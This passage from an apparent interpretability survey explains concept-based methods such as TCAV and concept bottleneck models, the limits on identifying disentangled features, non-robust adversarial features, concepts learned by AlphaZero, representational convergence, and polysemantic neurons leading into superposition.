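The linear classifier is another source of error. It is trained to separate two sets of points, and the vector that separates them best may tilt away from the concept to cancel out unrelated variation. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared this vector with a simpler one, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on pictures of skin lesions, so they could measure the true direction of change. The classifier's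 vector separated the two sets better, but the difference of averages was closer to the true direction in every layer they tested.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar difference for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best one for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of averages. Reusing an accurate probe's direction for steering is therefore likely to weaken the effect.

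The last step of TCAV, counting how many sensitivities are positive, adds noise. A sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 5, and a tiny change in the vector can turn the smaller one negative. The problem is worst for concepts with weak or no influence, which are often the ones an analyst is unsure about. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that adding random examples reduces the variance of the scores only up to a point, because the sensitivities of some images stay close to zero. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

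TCAV also needs someone to choose the concepts. Two later methods for image networks propose candidates automatically. ACE (Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019) cuts the pictures of a class into segments, groups segments with similar activations and ranks the groups by TCAV score. CRAFT (Fel and colleagues, 2023) factorises the activations of image patches into a small set of directions that combine by addition. A person then decides what the segments in each group, or the patches for each direction, have in common, which brings back the difficulties of judging pictures by eye.

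### Building the concepts in

Probes and TCAV work only if the network happens to have learned the concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) removes this uncertainty by training the network to predict named concepts. One part of the network, g, turns an input x into a score for each concept, and a second part, f, predicts the label from those scores alone:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

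To build such a model, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one neuron per concept, and penalised wrong concept scores during training. They compared three training procedures. The independent version trains f on the true concepts. The sequential version trains g first and then trains f on g's predictions. The joint version trains both at once to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error, so a small λ prioritises label accuracy.

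One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, and severity is graded from 0 to 3. The standard network's concept errors come from linear probes.

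| Model | Knee severity error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On the bird task, it reduced accuracy by two to seven percentage points. In both tasks, the bottleneck models predicted the concepts much more accurately than probes applied to a standard network. The knee task suits the method because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. The bird labels were cleaner than labels for individual photographs would be, because Koh and colleagues gave every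 bird of a species the same attributes.

The main advantage is that a person can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the model's bone spur score, and the severity grade will change with it. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the severity error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also improved bird identification, though a large gain required correcting several groups of related attributes. The simulation assumed that the experts never made mistakes.

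Correcting the concepts did not always help. In a joint knee model with λ set to 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. Training had prioritized predicting the label over predicting the concepts, so the scores no longer closely matched the clinical concepts they were named after.

### Leakage through the scores

A concept score is usually "soft", meaning a number such as 0.08 rather than a yes or no, and the extra precision can carry information unrelated to the concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates this with a network that must tell odd digits from even ones. It has only two concepts, such as "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". For the other eight digits, the right answer to both is no, so the concepts cannot separate odd from even among them. The network still reached high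 accuracy with soft scores. A 9 looks a little like a 4 and might score 0.08 for that concept, while an 8 might score 0.01, and the label predictor can learn to use such differences.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label y that the soft scores ĉ add to the yes-or-no concepts c:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

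Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. If the yes-or-no concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd, and adding the soft scores reduces this to 0.2 bits, the leakage is 0.8 bits. A score can also contain information about other concepts, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats as a separate kind of leakage.

Leakage undermines the reasons for having a bottleneck. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a reader can no longer take a score of 0.7 for "bone spur" as a 70% probability that there is one. Correcting a score may also erase hidden information that the label predictor depends on, which could explain why corrections made predictions worse in the knee model with the small λ.

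The most direct remedy is a hard bottleneck, which trains the concepts without the label and rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats this as free of leakage by definition. Accuracy falls, however, because the label predictor loses any information that the concept list does not cover. The bird results give a rough idea of how much. The independent model's label predictor was trained on true yes-or-no attributes, so it could not learn to exploit soft scores, and its error was 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model. Some of that gap may be due to the joint model's slightly better attribute predictions.

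Other designs try to keep the accuracy. Concept embedding models give each concept a vector instead of one number, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that this can increase leakage. Koh and colleagues suggested a side channel that carries information from the input straight to the label, but this channel may also contain the concept that a person is trying to correct. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), some models use extra training to remove concept information from the side channel.

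*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues for allowing leakage because a model restricted to its bottleneck can do substantially worse at its task. This is a good argument when accuracy is the goal and the list of concepts is incomplete, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know what a concept score of 0.7 means.

### Bottlenecks in language models

Labeling concepts by hand is expensive even for bird photos and knee X-rays, and a language model deals with far more subjects. Language models can now supply the labels, though not always correctly. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) estimates how uncertain each label is and accounts for this in training.

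*Concept Layers* (2025) inserts new layers into an existing language model. These layers project the model's internal vectors into a space where each dimension measures how closely the text relates to a named concept. A user can change the concept values while the model runs.

The company Guide Labs instead trained a model with concepts from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which has eight billion weights and 33,732 named concepts. To get the concepts, the company had a language model tag millions of documents and then merged tags with similar meanings. A smaller model then labeled 1.5 trillion tokens of training text with these concepts. Almost all the concepts are topics, 38% of them in science. About 80 describe tone, 38 concern references to demographic groups, and 8 relate to alignment.

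Steerling's bottleneck sits just before the final step, which gives every possible token y a score ℓ. The score is an exact sum:

ℓ(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ is the contribution of one named concept, and ρ is whatever the named concepts do not account for. If "Mediterranean cuisine" contributes 1.5 to the score of "olive", removing that concept at this step lowers the score by exactly 1.5. Finding a concept with a probe does not guarantee that removing it will change the score by a known amount.

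Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of compute, the penalty for adding the concepts did not grow with scale. Concept bottlenecks are therefore practical for language models of this size.

The concept names are less reliable than the arithmetic. Annotators judged whether lists of words typical of 100 concepts each formed a recognisable idea. They said yes in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters gave the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. A name that fits the word list may still not fully describe what the model stores under that concept. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports"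 concept that also encodes gender. The sum would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but the user would not know that gender was involved.

### What the list leaves out

Every method here that starts from a list of concepts can test only the concepts on that list. A probe needs labels, TCAV needs example pictures, and a bottleneck needs a name for each of its neurons. Kim and colleagues accepted that a translation into human concepts would never cover every human concept. Steerling's list is far longer than any earlier one, but it contains only concepts that a language model tagged in ordinary documents, and everything else goes into an unnamed remainder. ACE and CRAFT can propose a group of image patches that nobody specified in advance, but a person must still recognise what the patches share.

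This limit would matter for the classifiers that recognise fish partly by anglers' fingers. A list of concepts for identifying fish would include fins, scales and tails. Probes for all three could be perfectly accurate, and TCAV could correctly show that all three matter, without anyone learning that the classifiers also use fingers.

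## 2018 to 2025: features that do not match human concepts

Researchers can let an algorithm find concepts in the data instead of listing them by hand. In pictures of simple shapes, for example, the shapes vary in size, brightness and position. A network that learned one number for each of these factors would have readable features without anyone labelling the pictures. Researchers call this goal disentanglement. Their main tool was the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. Extra penalties during training push these numbers towards statistical independence.

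Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that recovering the separate factors behind unlabeled pictures is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data. Different sets of factors can produce the same pictures, so the pictures alone are not enough to identify the true set.

### Why the data cannot pick out the factors

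Suppose a shape's size z₁ and brightness z₂ are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero means average, and negative values mean smaller or darker than average. Rotating these coordinates by 45 degrees gives two new ones:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) ÷ √2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) ÷ √2

Each new coordinate is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this makes them independent. On a plot, the shapes form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so u₁ and u₂ have exactly the same statistics as z₁ and z₂.

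Each new coordinate mixes size with brightness, so it means something different from z₁ or z₂. A large shape of average brightness, with (z₁, z₂) = (1, 0), has the new coordinates (u₁, u₂) = (0.71, −0.71). Making a shape larger without changing its brightness raises u₁ and lowers u₂.

Two programs could draw these shapes. One picks z₁ and z₂ at random and draws the result. The other picks u₁ and u₂ at random, undoes the rotation to get z₁ and z₂, and then draws in the same way. Both produce the same pictures equally often. An algorithm given only the pictures cannot determine which program made them, so if its features match one program's factors, they mix up the other's. People would choose size and brightness, but that preference does not come from the pictures.

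Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. The factors need not be Gaussian, because one can transform each factor into a Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the first transformation.

Real data might still have enough structure for the methods to work in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, seven image datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points. They knew the factors that generated the images, so they could score each model against them. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point.

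Some runs scored well, but the researchers found no reliable way to recognise them without labels. They also tried reusing settings that had scored best elsewhere, but these did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time on a different image dataset and with a different measure of disentanglement.

### Assumptions that make features identifiable

Features are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general way to check this. A method makes assumptions about how the underlying factors are distributed and how they combine into activations. If a transformation of the factors leaves both kinds of assumption true, no amount of data can rule it out. The features are identifiable if the only such transformations are harmless, such as reordering the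 factors.

The 45-degree rotation passes both checks when the factors are Gaussian and combine linearly. Independent component analysis, a statistical method from the 1990s, excludes it by assuming that at most one factor is Gaussian. Suppose size and brightness are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the shapes fill a square on the plot. After the rotation, the square stands on one corner. When u₁ is at its maximum, u₂ has to be zero, which breaks the assumption that the factors are independent. This method works only for linear combinations, because independence is not enough to identify the factors if they can combine in any nonlinear way.

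Sparsity can replace statistical independence as the assumption that makes the directions unique. Suppose each activation vector is a sum of at most s directions from a large set, and every combination of s directions can occur. The directions are then unique, apart from their order and scale, if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With s = 3, this must hold for any six directions. Otherwise two different groups of three could add up to the same activation vector and be impossible to tell apart.

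Sparse autoencoders rely on a similar assumption, but Squires and Ravikumar point out that ordinary ones do not enforce the condition on the directions, so the guarantee does not automatically apply. In practice, sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can return very different features. Researchers can check the condition after training, but the guarantee also requires unlimited data and a network that stores its features as sparse linear sums. Researchers do not yet know what happens when a network does not store its features this way.

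Extra information can also make the solution unique. Locatello and colleagues suggest telling the algorithm which pictures share a factor, or using the order of frames in a video. All these results concern uniqueness, not whether the features match human concepts, so a method could recover exactly the features that a network uses and still return some that nobody has a word for.

### Patterns that people cannot see

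The best-known evidence for such features comes from adversarial examples, which are images with changes that are too small for people to notice but make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes alter real patterns in the data that predict the label but are invisible to people. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as glitches.

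They define a feature f as any function that assigns a number to an image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst small change δ that an attacker could make to each image:

average of [the lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

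A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, even one that is not robust or that people cannot see.

To test whether invisible patterns are really useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels looked wrong:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
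2. Change the pixels slightly until a standard classifier outputs "cat". To a person, the picture still shows a dog.
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network only on such pictures, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one experiment, the new label was random. In the other, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog was labeled "cat". Both experiments used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

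| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing because a network that had learned what dogs visibly look like from this training set would label every dog in the test set a cat. To score 43.7%, the network had to learn from the tiny changes and recognize the same patterns in unaltered photographs.

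The last row also helps answer one objection. Gabriel Goh showed that, with random labels, the changes can add weak robust features of the new class, which yield a small amount of accuracy. When each class always gets the same wrong label, the robust features instead point strongly to the wrong answer.

Other replies narrow the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that a new network could not learn to classify from, so some adversarial examples are glitches, as Ilyas and colleagues accept. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are closely linked to visible ones, and may respond to small but distinctive parts such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real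 Features* (2023) sets a harder test, whether a network can learn good general representations from non-robust features alone, and concludes that it cannot.

So non-robust features may be less strange than they first seemed, and they do not explain every adversarial example. The relabelling result still shows that a network can classify ordinary photographs using patterns that people overlook. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that methods which force explanations to look natural hide part of what the model uses. Feature visualisation may do this, since some of the noise its penalties remove could be part of what the unit detects.

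Networks can also weigh visible features differently than people do. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely mostly on shape. The networks tended to classify a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant. Training on pictures with altered textures made them rely more on shape. Cat shapes and cat fur occur together in ordinary photographs, so the label "cat" may seem to fit a feature that detects fur texture until someone tests it on an unusual picture.

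### Chess concepts that people already had

Image classifiers and language models learn from data that people made or labelled, so finding human concepts in them is unsurprising. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a better test of whether networks develop such concepts on their own, because it learned entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. A tree search then uses the network to explore sequences of moves.

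McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations. Some concepts, such as king safety and threats, were components of the scoring formula in Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The researchers programmed another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a separate probe for each concept, at each layer and at many points during the network's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. Probes on the raw board and on the untrained network served as controls.

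Many concepts could be partly or largely read from the trained network. Probe accuracy often stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps. After that, it rose steeply over the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth of 20 blocks. The researchers also predicted the network's estimate of the result from the difference in piece counts alone. The weights in their formula came close to the values players conventionally give the pieces. Material became important early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later.

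Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and former world chess champion, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw these results. He judged that the network first learned what the pieces were worth and then improved mainly at evaluating attacks on the king, which fits the order in the statistics.

AlphaZero's features only partly matched human concepts. In all 12 cases where the probe for Stockfish's total score most overestimated White's position, White could take Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little because its search can stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its formula doesn't have to look ahead. A successful probe for "Stockfish's score" may therefore be measuring a related but different quantity. Stockfish's "threats" concept also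 became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero grew stronger.

The later layers were also largely unexplained. When the researchers split these layers' activations into additive parts without using labels, they could not interpret most of the parts. The probes also do not show that AlphaZero uses the concepts to choose its moves.

### Chess concepts that people did not have

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge encoded in AlphaZero that the best human players lacked. They had no labelled examples of these concepts, so they used AlphaZero's own choices to find some. They started with positions in which two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they took the line of play that the search selected and several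 inferior lines that it had considered.

They assumed that a concept is a direction v in the network's activation space and that it helps to explain the choice. Writing aₜ for the activation vector after t moves, they looked for a v such that, at every step:

v · aₜ(chosen line) ≥ v · aₜ(inferior line)

Among the vectors that satisfied these conditions, the method picked the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the method reversed the inequality.

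*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, tested the general approach on labelled concepts. In the main layer studied, the inequalities held for 99% of new examples when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, but for only 76% when the concept came from Stockfish's formula. The method is therefore less dependable for the complex concepts that matter most here.

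A vector that fits a few positions may be meaningless, so Schut and colleagues filtered the candidates, first by testing whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For useful concepts, the student improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

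The other filter measured novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then rebuilt the concept vector from the k most important directions of each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this measure was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. The two filters would leave about 175 of 10,000 candidates. The measure shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but it doesn't rule out that a person has had the idea before.

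Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. After solving the first round, they studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

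| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because so few people took part. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have tested this, as the comparison with random positions did for the student network.

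One concept shows how hard the results are to put into words. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. In another puzzle for this concept, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers described the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but said it wasn't clear exactly what the two examples had in common. After studying the concept, the grandmaster still improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. People may therefore learn to predict some of a network's choices from examples even when nobody can describe the feature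 behind them.

### The case for convergence

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to be small. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth developed in AI safety research, many different kinds of mind should arrive at similar concepts because the structure of the world makes certain summaries useful. For instance, a gas's temperature and pressure affect distant things much more than the positions of its individual molecules do.

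Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different neural networks are coming to represent data in more similar ways, and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As image models and language models grow, items that are close together or far apart in one kind of model are increasingly likely to be so in the other.

By 2026, researchers widely accepted that networks converge to some extent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence "overwhelming" but adds that researchers do not agree on what the networks are converging to. They also disagree about how far the similarity extends, partly because they measure it in different ways. One measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours are the same in two networks. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities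 between items. Two networks could both place poodles next to beagles but differ in how far they place dogs from wolves or cars.

The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis came from the nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a more modest "Aristotelian" version, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. After a correction for chance similarity, agreement on neighbours still grew with model size, but most of the growth in CKA disappeared. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying the correction to the highest score across many layers can itself remove the growth in CKA. They consider global convergence an open question.

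*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared trained and untrained language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. Their average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 after training but 0.864 with random weights, so some of the similarity comes from the models' shared design rather than from learning. Trained models were most similar in the layers that process the input and on hard problems that they failed to solve. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the measured similarity also reflects spurious correlations.

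Even if all networks learned the same features, those features might not match human concepts. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to networks learning similar non-robust features, and they found some support for this explanation. They trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool one network. The designs that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by that network's adversarial examples. If this explanation is right, networks are converging partly on patterns that people cannot see.

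Networks of the same design can also learn different solutions. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared how the resulting networks replied to the Ruy Lopez, a famous chess opening. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply almost as high a probability, although experts consider the two moves equally good. This shows that equally extensive training need not lead to one way of playing, though it does not prove that the networks learned different concepts.

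### The same output from a different inside

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that a network's internal organisation improves with its performance. They compared pairs of small networks that produce identical output but were created in different ways.

Each network generates one picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns that pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture and covers every input the network can receive, so the researchers can also draw a complete map of each hidden neuron's activity, which would be impossible for a language model.

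One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing variants they found interesting, without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained the other with ordinary gradient methods to reproduce one of these pictures, such as a skull. To make the two easier to compare, they converted the evolved network into a standard layered form that performs the same computation.

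The hidden neurons of the two networks were very different. Those in the evolved network built the picture from orderly parts, whereas the trained network had what Kumar and colleagues call a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the information behind one concept is split up, as if a program contained several copies of the same routine for different cases. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes unrelated things. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that control hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. When the researchers varied individual weights, the changes affected one meaningful aspect of the picture at a time much more often in the evolved networks.

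If large models are organised this way, a probe might detect one copy of a concept and miss the others. Auditors who ablated only that copy could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept.

The experiment used tiny networks that each draw one picture, so the evidence for large models is so far only an analogy. The two kinds of network also differed in more than their goals. Evolution could add neurons and choose their activation functions, whereas gradient training worked with a fixed design. Kumar and colleagues show that networks can behave identically on every possible input without having similar features inside, but they do not claim that all networks trained by gradient descent have tangled features. The readable neurons that Bau and colleagues found in image classifiers suggest that ordinary training does not always tangle features.

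### New words for machine concepts

If a network has a concept that people lack, calling it by the nearest existing word may mislead them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words instead. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found in a language model in 2017. Its activation correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative, but the name "sentiment" encourages people to assume that it matches the human concept. A name such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind them that the differences still need investigation.

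A good new word would also have a useful level of detail. A full record of a network's calculations is exact but too long to understand, and a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict a particular move. Words that last in ordinary language tend to be specific enough to inform and general enough to use often. They also combine with other words, so someone who knows a new term could use it in a question or an instruction.

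In a first demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained only the starting vectors of these words, using examples of preferred responses, and left the model's weights unchanged. One new word let users control the length of responses, and another made repeated responses more varied. A third stood for responses that the model itself rates as good, so people could use it in prompts and study the results.

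Hewitt and colleagues doubt that larger models will come to share human concepts. They argue that adversarial examples will probably persist and that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap between human and machine concepts. They accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but compare this to having to define "house" every time one wants to mention a house.

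The words for length and variety carry human ideas into the model, so they demonstrate control more than understanding. Only the word for a good response carries a model's idea to people, who still have to work out what it means from its effects. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. The grandmasters, by contrast, learned to apply some of AlphaZero's ideas without having words for them.

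## 2020 to 2022: why one neuron responds to several things

Network Dissection gave each neuron in an image classifier at most one label. A label does not show how the network computes the neuron's activation or what else the neuron responds to. To find out, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and the weights between them, mostly in InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). In *Zoom In*, they called a set of features joined by weights a circuit.

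The researchers most closely studied curve detectors, which are neurons in an early layer. Each responds to curved lines and edges of one orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels, and together they cover every orientation. Images synthesised to activate a curve detector showed curves, and so did the photographs that activated it most. Drawn curves activated it when they were near the expected orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. As the researchers rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started.

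The weights gave a separate check on what the neurons detect. A curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and the positive weights between them form a curve, so the neuron adds up short pieces along the length of a curve. Later neurons for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors. When the researchers set a curve detector's weights by hand to follow this account, it behaved much like the original. They could not rule out that the neurons also fire, rarely or weakly, for something else.

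The approach also worked on features that nobody had predicted. One family of neurons responds to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. In another circuit, separate neurons detect dogs' heads facing left and right, inhibit each other, and feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons, or sometimes other directions in a layer, are usually understandable.

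### The cat-and-car neuron

Olah and colleagues called neurons that respond to several different things polysemantic. One of them, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its synthetic images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it was not just detecting a shape that all three share.

A neuron that responds to varied inputs is polysemantic only if those inputs are unrelated. The dog-head neurons, for example, fire for different views of one thing. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text, that responds to Spider-Man, pictures of spiders and the written word "spider". OpenAI compared it to a "Halle Berry" neuron in the human brain. As Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* recounts, neuroscientists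 reported in 2005 that this cell fired for pictures of the actor, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. The inputs that activate each of these neurons share one idea, unlike a cat's face and a car, which have no obvious connection. Deciding which inputs count as related is still a matter of judgement.

Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to interpreting circuits. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can consider individually.

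A circuit for cars in InceptionV1 suggested how such neurons arise. In a middle layer, one neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the car neuron feeds into several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already distinguished cars from dogs, so an inability to do so can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues proposed that mixing them saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear at the same place in a photograph, so a later layer could still determine which was present from the combination of active neurons. They called this superposition, but Cammarata rejected that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) because no later neuron uses the combination.

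### A toy model of superposition

The car circuit was a single example in a network whose true features nobody knows. Elhage and colleagues therefore built networks small enough to understand completely and trained them on invented features, so they could compare what a network stored with those features.

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. These directions would overlap slightly, so when one feature is active, others would appear weakly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference. It does little harm if features are sparse, because few are then active together.

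The toy network compresses a list of n feature values, x, into a shorter vector h with m entries, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ that stores feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction, which gives one reading per feature. The constants b shift the readings, and ReLU cuts negative ones to zero. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ and the total taken over all training examples:

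L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance is how much a feature helps with the task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very important for a classifier that tells dog breeds apart.

Three features in a plane show how the network can recover more features than it has dimensions. Place their directions 120 degrees apart, with length 1 and b = 0:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then h = (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values. If features 1 and 2 are active, then h = (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU turns these into 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature reads as half its true value. If all three are active, their directions cancel, h is zero and nothing can be recovered.

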